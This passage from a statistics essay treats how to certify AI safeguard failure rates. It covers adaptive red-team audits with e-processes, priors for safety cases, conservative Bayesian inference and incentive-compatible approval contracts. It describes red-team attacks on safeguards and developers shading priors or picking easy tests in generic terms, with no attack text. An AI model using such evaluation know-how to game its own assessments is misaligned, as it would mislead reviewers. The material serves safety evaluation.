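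Each hypothesis has its own e-process. If the standard is 85% correct answers and an auditor suspects that the system gets only 50% right on some group, a wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row turn $1 into $37, which is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that the system meets the standard on that group. The auditor can switch to another group at any time, because if every group meets the standard, no way of choosing groups lets the auditor expect a profit.

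Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, an anytime-valid test's chance of correctly passing a system cannot exceed its permitted error rate. An auditor with a budget of 40 tests might find no failures in the first 30. A second auditor might make the same 30 choices and get the same answers, then discover a failing group and keep testing it. Their records are identical after 30 tests, so a rule that often passed the system at that point for the first auditor would pass it just as often for the second, where passing is an error. The test of the auditor's null therefore starts only when the budget runs out. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 and the bet used earlier, it would then need 3,327 clean tests on top of the budget.

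The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou and colleagues simulated which questions a model answered correctly, so they knew where the failure modes were. Accuracy in biology and physics stayed at or above the 85% standard. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the worst version, 50–75% in a middle one and 60–77% in the mildest, and a fourth version had no failure mode. They ran each method 100 times, with a budget of 40 and at most 250 tests.

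Their adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned from the text of the questions which ones the model would probably get wrong. It retrained after every answer and sampled from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, or explored if none looked bad enough. The best e-process for this auditor adjusted its bet to the failure rates seen so far and spread its money over different starting times, so that early, uninformed choices did not ruin it. An auditor who knew the failing group from the start could prove the failure in as few as 15–25 tests. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one. (No false alarms in 100 runs is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%.)

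In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below a standard of 83%. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories' scores, yet it sampled the weak ones far more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. Among auditors that were not told where to look, the same e-process again found the problem most often and with the fewest annotations.

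Passing was much less informative. In the first experiment, auditors that sampled evenly across known groups, or followed a model trained beforehand, frequently passed systems that had a failure mode. These systems passed because the auditors were bad at finding failures, not because of statistical error. Good auditors also needed substantially more tests to pass a sound system, since they kept finding its weaker areas. A system may therefore pass quickly just because the audit was easy.

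Zhou and colleagues show that passing an audit implies that no failure mode exists if the budget grows without limit and the auditor is certain to end up in a failing group whenever one exists. A real red team has a finite budget, and nobody can verify that it would have found every weakness. A safety case that relies on a passed audit therefore needs separate evidence of the team's skill. One option is to plant known weaknesses in copies of the system and count how many the team finds.

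Choosing hard cases helps less when the aim is to estimate an average. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds anytime-valid confidence bounds on a model's overall benchmark score and tests several ways of choosing the next question. On some datasets, random selection did better than the adaptive rules.

### When to stop looking for new kinds of failure

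Developers can often fix a failure they have seen, and they worry more about kinds they haven't. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use e-processes to limit the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have catalogued many animals and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species.

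Each session scores 1 if it shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and the gambler bets that the chance of a 1 is below some limit. This chance can only fall during testing, because each discovery leaves fewer kinds of failure to find. An upper limit on the chance earlier in testing therefore still holds now, although past results would normally be a poor guide to the next one when the chance changes.

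Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had identified failures in the sessions, and the researchers grouped these failures into 538 kinds. The true chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15%. Their rule needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. When they used an automatic grader and checked only a sample of its verdicts, the rule needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

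These limits are far from 1 in 1,000. To certify that figure, the method would need at least 2,998 sessions even if no new failure appeared, because each session can multiply the money by at most 1.001. The method also treats all failures alike. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a very rare failure could do enormous harm and still fit within the certified chance.

### Does a Bayesian need to know why testing stopped?

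Many Bayesians regard these methods as unnecessary. Bayes' rule uses only the likelihood of the actual results, and for k failures in n tests the likelihood is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k), regardless of why the testers stopped. Under the more general likelihood principle, two sets of results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about θ.

The two approaches can disagree about whether it matters when a team planned to stop testing. Suppose two teams each run 5,000 tests and see one failure, on the last test. The first team had planned to run 5,000 tests, and the second had planned to stop at the first failure. For the first team, the p-value is 0.040, the chance that a borderline system fails at most once in 5,000 tests. For the second, it is 0.0067, the chance that such a system passes at least 4,999 tests before failing. In both cases, a Bayesian with a uniform prior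 has 96.0% credence that the system is safe enough. It does seem odd that identical results should count differently because of what a team intended.

This freedom depends on the Bayesian seeing all the results. Suppose again that the developer reruns the 2,995-test campaign on a borderline system until one campaign has no failures, and that this takes ten campaigns with 28 failures in total. A reviewer who sees all 29,950 tests has 59% credence that the system is safe enough, while one who sees only the last campaign and treats it as the only one has 95%.

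A Bayesian who suspects selective reporting can account for it by asking how likely each system was to lead to the report. A single campaign is about 15 times as likely to be clean with a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 as with a borderline one. If the developer would have run up to ten campaigns and reported only a clean one, a clean report is almost certain from the better system and 40% likely from the borderline one, so the ratio falls to 2.5. If the developer would have kept running campaigns until one was clean, both systems would eventually have produced a clean report, so the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't help tell them apart. A Bayesian can therefore ignore why a campaign stopped, but still has to know how the developer chose what to submit.

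### Stopping when the credence reaches 95%

Now suppose the developer reports everything but stops as soon as the reviewer's credence passes 95%. With a uniform prior, this happens after 2,994 tests with no failures, 4,741 with one, and so on. These numbers are almost the same as the frequentist ones, so checking repeatedly has the same effect. A borderline system passes within 10,000 tests about 12% of the time. This chance rises very slowly with further testing and approaches 100% if testing never ends.

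To a frequentist, this refutes the claim that the stopping rule doesn't matter. Bayesians reply that a uniform prior gives zero probability to a failure rate exactly at the limit. A system that fails 2 times in 1,000 has only about a 0.3% chance of passing, however long the developer keeps testing. If real systems' failure rates follow the prior, at least 95% of the systems approved at 95% credence will be safe enough, whatever the stopping rule.

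I find this reply convincing for a prior that somebody actually believes. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) examines the priors that people use in practice. It starts from a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which drew the true effects from the prior and stopped sampling once the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. The calculated odds were right. Among cases with odds of 5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis was true five times as often as the other.

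de Heide and Grünwald then fixed the true effect at one plausible value instead of drawing it from the prior. In their example, a new fertiliser raised the average height of wheat from 100 to 130 centimetres. With a fixed sample size, the odds were slightly off. With optional stopping, they were much further off, and testing that stopped early overstated the evidence for an effect. They conclude that stopping rules are harmless for Bayesians who truly believe their priors, but that optional stopping makes the results more sensitive to a badly chosen prior.

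De Heide and Grünwald suggest testing whether someone believes a prior by asking whether they would bet on it. The Jeffreys prior makes a rate within 0.01 of either 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as one between 0.49 and 0.51. When they offered several users of this prior a bet at slightly better odds than that, most declined. The uniform prior would probably fail this test too in a safety case, since few reviewers would bet at even odds that a system's safeguards fail more than half the time.

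Some standard priors depend on the stopping rule, so a reviewer who uses one has to ask what the rule was. The Jeffreys prior, for example, takes a different form when testers stop at a set number of failures instead of a set number of tests. For the two teams with one failure in 5,000 tests, it gives a credence of 98.1% for the team that set the number of tests and 99.3% for the team that set the number of failures.

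### Where the two approaches meet

A Bayesian analysis also has the frequentist guarantee when the null hypothesis is a single failure rate. The Bayes factor is the ratio by which the data change the odds between two hypotheses. In this case, the Bayes factor against the null is an e-process, as de Heide and Grünwald explain. The bet on 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 1,000 is an example. A reviewer who considers only these two rates and starts with even odds reaches 95% credence in the lower one when the ratio is 19, which takes 3,270 clean tests. By Ville's inequality, a borderline system has at most a 1-in-19 chance of ever reaching that ratio.

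The guarantee can disappear when the null hypothesis covers many rates and the Bayesian averages over them. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the Bayes factor in that case is an e-value on average over the prior, but not necessarily for every rate that the null includes. For example, a reviewer might put 50% on the system being safe enough and 50% on it being unsafe, and spread each half evenly over the possible rates. As before, most of the doubt then concerns terrible systems, so the credence that the system is safe enough passes 95% after only 18 clean tests. A borderline system has a 98% chance of passing those tests.

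The e-process avoids this by comparing the results with the borderline system, which is the hardest unsafe system to detect. Reviewers who disagree can also each apply its value to their own prior odds. Suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who started out 10% confident in the lower rate would need a value of 171, or 5,710 clean tests, to reach 95%, while one who started at 50% would need a value of only 19. Polson and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. They note that Ville's inequality bounds the error rate for any threshold, while the best threshold for a decision depends on the prior odds and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

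## Choosing a prior that a sceptical reviewer can accept

A credence of 95% after 3,000 clean tests depends partly on the uniform prior, which is only one option. Suppose the developer proposes Beta(1, 4000) instead. Under that prior, the credence that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 0.999^4000, or 1.8%, so the developer is 98% sure that the system is safe enough before anyone has tested it. The mathematics is correct, so a reviewer who objects to this prior has to question whether what the developer knows justifies it.

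### Priors as imagined tests

The parameters of a Beta prior act as counts of imagined tests. An assessor who started with a uniform prior would hold Beta(1, 4000) after 3,999 tests without a failure. A developer who proposes Beta(1, 4000) as a prior is therefore asking for credit for those tests, and the reviewer can ask what evidence justifies it.

The imagined tests also dilute the real ones. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, write the updated estimate as a weighted average. If the prior has a mean failure rate p₀ and a strength of n₀ imagined tests, then after k failures in n real tests the estimate is

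(n₀ × p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n).

The strength of a Beta prior is a + b, which is 4,001 here, so 3,000 real tests get only 43% of the weight. Even if two of them fail, the credence that the system is safe enough is still 97%. A reviewer who adopted this prior and approved at 95% credence would pass a borderline system 42% of the time, because that is its chance of failing at most two tests.

### Uniform and sceptical priors

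Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it. A uniform prior leaves that knowledge out, though it can look modest because it carries only as much weight as two tests. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that treating every performance level as equally likely is often unreasonable. They prefer mildly informative priors that data can easily overturn.

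A sceptical reviewer might know that earlier safeguards failed about 1 time in 100 and want a prior with that mean. Beta(1, 99) has that mean, but after 3,000 clean tests it gives 95.5% credence that the system is safe enough, slightly more than the uniform prior does. This is because it gives more weight to failure rates close to zero, and clean tests shift credence towards those rates. Beta(2, 198) has the same mean but gives almost no weight to rates near zero. It is equivalent to a uniform prior followed by 198 tests with one failure. Its credence starts at 1.7%, reaches 83% after 3,000 clean tests, and takes 4,543 to reach 95%.

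### Borrowing from earlier models

Most developers have tested earlier versions, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) presents a Bayesian method for scoring language models that lets evaluators reuse such evidence "when justified". Someone has to choose how much credit to give the earlier tests, and that choice can determine whether the new version needs any tests of its own. Suppose the target is 95% credence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the previous version passed 10,000 tests without a failure. With full credit for those tests, or even 30%, the new version needs none. With 10% credit (statisticians call this kind of discounted prior a power prior), the prior is Beta(1, 1001), which gives only 63% credence, and the new version must pass 1,994 tests without a failure.

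A hierarchical model estimates how much to discount evidence from earlier versions by looking at how much those versions differed. Suppose five earlier versions had failure rates of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 in 1,000, all measured accurately. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is roughly Beta(0.8, 459), so the earlier versions' results together count for about as much as 460 tests of the new version. Testing the old versions more would hardly change that, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between versions. Five versions give only a rough estimate of those differences, so a full hierarchical model would use a wider prior.

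| Prior | Credence that the system is safe enough before testing | After 3,000 clean tests | After one failure in 3,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 95% | 80% | 2,994 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 198) | 1.7% | 83% | 62% | 4,543 |
| Five earlier versions, Beta(0.8, 459) | 47% | 98% | 89% | about 2,100 |
| Developer's proposal, Beta(1, 4000) | 98% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0 |

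HiBayES fits models of this kind to evaluation results. It uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group of tests towards the overall average, most strongly where a group has little data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Combining all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the scores for the two domains, with a wide interval.

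*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (presented at ICML 2026) compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the noise between runs of one task from the differences between tasks. A red team that repeats the same attack reduces only the noise between runs. Hierarchical models require more assumptions, as NIST points out in its guidance on them, but evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

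The priors inside a hierarchical model need checking too. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior on the difference between domains makes a gap of more than a few percentage points unlikely, but the actual gap was 37 points. The data from thousands of questions overrode the prior. With only 20 questions per domain, the model would have pulled the two scores much closer together. Anyone who reused the same priors for safeguard failures would start with a credence of roughly one in a million that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which would expose both problems. It means simulating results from the prior alone and asking whether they look plausible.

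Any prior that borrows from earlier versions' results treats the new version as exchangeable with the old ones. A reviewer can test this assumption by asking whether someone who knew only how each version was built could have guessed which one's results would differ from the rest. If the developer has only adjusted a filter, that person probably couldn't. But a different training method or much stronger capabilities would make the new version easy to pick out, and the old results should then count for little or nothing.

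### When the prior and the data disagree

Suppose the developer gives the 10,000 clean tests full weight in its prior, and the new version then fails 3 of its first 500 tests, six times the permitted rate. The posterior is Beta(4, 10498), which still gives 99.3% credence that the system is safe enough, while a uniform prior would give 0.2%. The conflict between the old and new results becomes apparent only when someone calculates how improbable the new failures were under the developer's prior. Three or more failures in 500 tests had a probability of about 1 in 9,300, which is strong evidence that the old results don't carry over.

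The robot paper by Zhao and colleagues uses a set of priors, so that a conflict between the prior and the data widens the range of estimates. The assessor gives one range for the prior's mean and another for its strength. If the mean failure rate is between 1 and 5 in 10,000 and the strength is equivalent to between 1,000 and 10,000 tests, then 3 failures in 500 tests produce estimates from 3.8 to 23 in 10,000. This range is almost five times as wide as the original one and includes the limit of 10 in 10,000, so the assessor can no longer say whether the system meets the limit.

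Another remedy is to reserve some credence for a uniform prior. If the developer puts 90% on the borrowed prior and 10% on the uniform one, credence that the system is safe enough falls to 31% after the three failures. The mixture does little, however, to stop a few passes from raising credence too much. Credence starts at 90% before testing and exceeds 95% after two passes. As before, the first few passes remove most of the doubt that comes from the uniform prior. A reviewer who wants the 10% doubt to last has to put it on systems that are only slightly too dangerous.

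### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence can support, such as a credence t that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, rather than a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The assessor finds the one that gives the lowest posterior credence that the system is safe enough, and reports that credence.

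The probability of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − θ)^3000 for a failure rate θ, so a clean run favours low rates. The credence t has to lie between 0 and 1 in 10,000. The least favourable place within that range is the top, at exactly 1 in 10,000, where the clean run supports it least. The remaining 1 − t has to lie somewhere above 1 in 10,000. Up to 1 in 1,000 it would still count as safe enough, so the worst case moves all of it past the limit. It stops just above 1 in 1,000 because those are the unsafe systems that testing takes longest to rule out. The guaranteed posterior credence is therefore

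t × 0.9999^3000 / (t × 0.9999^3000 + (1 − t) × 0.999^3000).

The two powers are 0.741 and 0.0497, so the clean run multiplies the odds by about 15.

| Stated credence t | Guaranteed credence after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% | Chance that a borderline system passes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 5,710 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 830 | 44% |

The seemingly oversimplified reviewer in the discussion of e-processes, who considered only the rates 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, is the worst case among all reviewers who hold the same t. The multiplier is also the gambler's money from the same bet, so for clean runs, conservative Bayesian inference amounts to multiplying an e-process by the assessor's starting odds. A frequentist would worry about the last column. With t at 0.9, the method is conservative about everything except t, and if t is wrong,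 a borderline system passes nearly half the time.

The method can't support a claim stronger than the one the assessor started with. If the assessor states only a credence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, no amount of failure-free operation can justify a claim that it is at most 1 in 20,000, because one of the permitted priors puts no credence on rates below 1 in 10,000.

### Miles driven without a fatality

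The best-known application is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The formula behind the 2,995-test rule gave 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide the evidence.

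Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) redid the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They supposed that a company aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers and has some credence, before road testing, that it has succeeded. If that prior credence is 90%, 69 million miles without a death are enough to reach 95% credence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. The method can therefore require fewer miles than the classical test, depending on the prior credence.

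Zhao and colleagues also considered a case with 43 deaths and a claim that the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers. Supporting that claim requires 6.4 billion miles of driving with a uniform prior and 79 billion with conservative Bayesian inference, even when it starts from the 90% credence.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles without a driver. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but the RAND calculation assumes an unchanged system and no deaths. The cars also drove those miles in service, so the total could not have informed the decision to deploy them.

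Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many miles a new version of a car needs if the old version has driven the full 69 million without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99% credence that it is no worse, it needs 19 million, and with 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. It can need more because it starts with only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse, not with the old version's 90% starting credence.

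A longer clean record for the old version can even lower the guaranteed credence in its successor. In the 1-in-1,000 example, suppose t is 0.9 for the old version and the reviewer is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The guaranteed credence in the untested new version is 98% after 3,000 clean tests of the old one, but only 82% after 30,000. The longer record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and the worst-case prior pairs a nearly perfect old version with a worse new one. Extrapolating a trend doesn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues warn that falling failure rates across updates are weak evidence about the latest update, which may have broken the pattern even if no one has seen it fail yet.

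### Conservative answers to the wrong question

The least favourable prior depends on the question. Suppose t is 0.1 and the reviewer wants to know the chance that the next attack succeeds. After 3,000 clean tests, the least favourable prior for that question puts the other 90% of the probability on a failure rate of about 8 in 10,000, since higher rates are less compatible with the clean run. That rate is below the limit, so a reviewer who reused this prior to ask whether the failure rate is below the limit would get a credence of 100%, when the guaranteed figure is 62%. Zhao and colleagues give similar examples for cars and find that the errors are always optimistic.

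With t at 0.9, a single failure in 3,000 tests lowers the guaranteed credence from 99% to zero. The least favourable prior puts t on failure rates so low that a failure would have been practically impossible, which leaves the unsafe rate as the only explanation. To avoid this, the assessor has to state a floor for the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues justify theirs by hardware faults such as burst tyres, which no software can prevent. The floor is harder to choose for safeguards, and the result depends heavily on it. A floor of 1 in a million gives a guaranteed credence of 15%, while 1 in 100,000 gives 64%.

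Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to predictions, with or without past failures. Under a uniform prior, meeting Littlewood and Wright's 46-demand requirement takes 4,602 clean demands. Salako and Muhammad keep only the credence that the uniform prior puts on each of three intervals: below 1 in a million, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The number of clean demands needed then rises to 46,861. It falls back towards 4,602 as the assessor specifies more intervals, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the prior's exact shape within the three intervals, which nobody had evidence for.

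Their results can be harsher still after a failure. If the upper dividing point were 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a single failure would rule out approval under the same requirement, however many demands the system then handled without failing. Salako and Muhammad argue that such results accurately reflect how little the assessor has claimed to know. That seems logically right, but a developer who faces an impossible requirement will want to add a belief, and the reviewer should check that there is evidence for it.

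Poor records cause a similar problem. Safeguards can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless request, and a log may record both as failures without distinguishing them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this for a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. They show that an assessor who tries to read such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

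### Where the first credence comes from

The obvious objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that somebody still has to supply t. Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that how best to obtain such statements from mixed evidence is still an open question. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction proved free of safety faults after long use. They also expect high credences mainly where the learned system has a simple backup that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

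Few earlier frontier AI systems have a long, well-documented record, and many safeguards are learned models. A t of 0.9 would therefore be mostly judgement, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to judge generously. The objection holds against any safety case that asserts a high t without justifying it.

That objection has less force if the calculation runs backwards, from the desired credence to the prior it requires. After 3,000 clean tests, a reviewer reaches 95% only by starting with at least 56% credence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. The safety case can state that requirement and let each reader decide whether they meet it. It also has to specify the rate, because if the evidence supports only a statement about 1 in 2,000, the required credence rises to 81%.

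More testing quickly lowers the prior credence a reviewer must grant. A reviewer who grants only 1% credence to a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better needs 8,373 clean tests, less than three times the original number. If an automated red team has enough distinct attacks to try, running those tests may take less effort than settling the argument about t.

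## How developers' incentives affect priors and tests

The company that asks a reviewer to start with a high credence that a system is safe usually profits if the system is approved. It also chooses most of the tests, decides what counts as a failure, and can keep a system out of review. A reviewer therefore has to set rules knowing that developers will respond to them.

### What a developer can choose

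A developer often knows more about its system than any reviewer. The Beta(1, 4000) prior could honestly summarise 3,999 internal tests without a failure. The developer could also have picked it because it clears the 95% threshold, which would be shading, or stating a credence it doesn't hold in order to win approval. A reviewer can't distinguish these cases from the prior alone. A developer that ran the tests can show the logs, but they don't capture an engineer's unwritten suspicion that a filter is brittle.

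The definition of failure matters just as much. Suppose that none of 3,000 attacks obtains complete instructions, but three obtain part of them. If only complete instructions count as a failure, the p-value is 0.0497, and a uniform prior gives 95% credence that the system is safe enough. If partial instructions count too, the p-value is 0.65 and the credence is 35%. The definition affects both methods equally, so frequentists and Bayesians both need to settle it before testing starts.

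Economists study the choice of tests as "Bayesian persuasion", a theory that *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) credits to Kamenica and Gentzkow. The developer designs the test, and the reviewer knows the design and updates correctly on the result. The reviewer's average credence after the test must equal the credence before it, but the developer can choose how widely the possible results spread credence around that average. Suppose a reviewer starts 90% sure that a system is safe enough and requires 95% to approve it. A perfect test would win approval 90% of the time. If the developer instead uses a test that passes every safe system and 47% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the reviewer's credence to just over 95%. The developer then wins approval 94.7% of the time while reporting every result truthfully.

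A 5% limit on false approvals would rule that test out. A reviewer who started at 50% wouldn't need the limit, because a pass would convince them only if at most 5.3% of unsafe systems could pass. The frequentist limit adds most protection when the reviewer already trusts the developer. But it doesn't stop a developer from choosing easy attacks. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) describes how an experimenter can use simulation to learn which experiments to run for a given decision-maker, Bayesian or not.

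### When it pays to submit an unsafe system

A fixed error rate holds whatever the developer believes, but it also affects which developers apply for approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a drug company that pays $10 million for a trial and earns $1 billion if the regulator approves the drug. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of approval, a company that knows its drug is useless still expects a profit of $40 million (0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million). With an error rate of 0.5%, it would expect to lose $5 million. The break-even rate is the cost divided by the reward, which here is 1%. The developer of an unsafe AI system with the same costs and rewards would face the same calculation.

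The base rate of unsafe submissions depends partly on the test. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and the test has 80% power, 56% of approvals at the 5% significance level are mistakes. At the 0.5% level, companies that know their drugs are useless don't submit them, and in this simple model no approvals are mistakes.

Bates and colleagues also estimated what a company could expect to earn by submitting a placebo under simplified versions of US drug rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million.

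| Evidence required | Chance of approving a placebo | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

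The last rule is looser than usual practice, but the US regulator approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not. No single error rate is strict enough for every product, because the break-even rate falls as the product becomes more valuable.

### Contracts that unsafe developers would refuse

In principal-agent hypothesis testing, the regulator (the principal) announces a contract before the developer (the agent) decides whether to apply. A developer that applies pays an entry cost C, runs tests and receives a reward that depends on the results, such as a licence to earn up to a certain profit. The contract is null-deterring if the expected reward for a developer with an unsafe system is at most C.

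In other words, the reward divided by C must be an e-value. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants gets the best worst-case result from exactly these contracts. Under any other contract, some unsafe developers can expect a profit, and there might be enough of them to outweigh the benefits from the safe ones.

The regulator doesn't need to know what approval is worth either, because a developer that can choose any e-value as its contract will do best with an all-or-nothing test whose error rate is C divided by the value of approval. With the figures above, the developer would choose a 1% test.

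*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to developers who watch the results arrive and choose when to stop testing. The average reward for an unsafe system must then be at most C under every stopping rule. If the developer receives one payment at the end, this condition holds exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-process.

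Interim payments are harder to design, because the regulator can't take them back if the evidence later weakens. Suppose the entry cost is $10 million and the regulator pays $10 million times the highest value the e-process has reached, with that value capped at 100. The developer of a borderline system would receive about $56 million on average, because it would keep the money from a lucky early run even if later results were worse.

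Chugg and colleagues solve this by paying at milestones. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe system has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching evidence level a, so a payment of r at that level costs the regulator at most r/a on average. The contract is null-deterring if these bounds add up to no more than the entry cost. For example, with an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could pay $100 million at evidence level 20 and another $500 million at level 100. The bounds add up to 100/20 + 500/100 = 10 million dollars, which equals the entry cost.

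With the earlier bet on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a system reaches the first milestone after 3,327 clean tests and the second after 5,115. The payments could be a limited release followed by a wider one. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 will eventually reach both milestones and earn $600 million. One that fails 1 time in 2,000, which is still safe enough, has a 51% chance of reaching the first and a 36% chance of reaching the second, so its developer would earn about $230 million on average.

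Such a contract keeps unsafe developers out but doesn't make the others report their failure rates honestly. Suppose the reward is the entry cost, C, times the final e-value after 3,000 tests, and the developer chooses which failure rate to bet on. A developer whose system fails 1 time in 10,000 expects 11.4 times its entry cost if it bets on that rate, but 14.9 times if it bets that the system never fails. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that ordinary likelihood-ratio rewards encourage this kind of exaggeration. For several other kinds of data, it constructs contracts under which an honest report earns the most. These require the developer to report before a verifiable experiment. Ramdas considers manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle".

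Deterrence can also discourage developers who have good products but aren't sure of them. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* models a developer who starts with a Beta prior and updates it after each trial, and a regulator that promises to refund part of the testing costs if it approves the product. In simulations based on antibiotic development, the scheme raised social benefit by more than 35% compared with standard, non-sequential trials.

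### What the decision to submit reveals

A Bayesian regulator can treat a developer's application as evidence. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), Bates, Jordan and colleagues use this to limit the share of mistaken approvals without choosing a prior. Let C be the cost of applying, R the value of approval and τ the test's false approval rate. A developer that applies only when it expects a profit must believe that its chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that its system is both unsafe and approved is at most τ. Dividing the second bound by the first shows that the probability that an approved system is unsafe is at most τR/C.

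With C/R at 1%, a τ of 0.25% caps that probability at 25%. The paper recommends this ratio for drugs, on the grounds that rejecting an effective drug usually does more harm than approving a useless one. With AI, approving a dangerous system probably does more harm than rejecting a safe one. Lowering the cap to 5% would require a τ of 0.05%, or 7,598 tests without a failure if the maximum acceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

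The probability in this result comes from the developer's own prior, which may be wrong. Bates and colleagues therefore prove a second version that doesn't require developers' beliefs to be correct. It gives the same limit on the expected share of mistakes, provided that the applicants' combined expected profit, calculated from their true chances of approval, is not negative. A company that accepts years of losses to gain market share could break that condition.

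A developer's decision to apply is very weak evidence that its system is safe when approval is worth far more than testing costs. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) calculate that a developer will apply only if it puts the probability that its system is unsafe at no more than (1 − C/R)/(1 − τ), where C is the cost of testing, R is the value of approval and τ is the chance that an unsafe system passes. With C/R at 1% and τ at 0.25%, this limit is 99.2%, so nearly all the assurance in an approval comes from the strict test.

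A regulator can learn more about a developer's credence by offering a menu of contracts. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion and the regulator offers two tests. The lenient one requires 2,995 clean tests, which a borderline system passes 5% of the time and a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 passes 74% of the time. The strict one requires 5,296, which the same systems pass 0.5% and 59% of the time. If these are the only two possible failure rates, a developer with 90% credence in the lower one expects to gain $142 million more from the lenient test than from the strict one, while a developer with 50% credence expects to gain $99 million more. A surcharge of $131 million on the lenient test would therefore lead the confident developer to pay and the doubtful one to take the strict test. In both cases, a pass would raise credence in the lower failure rate to about 99%.

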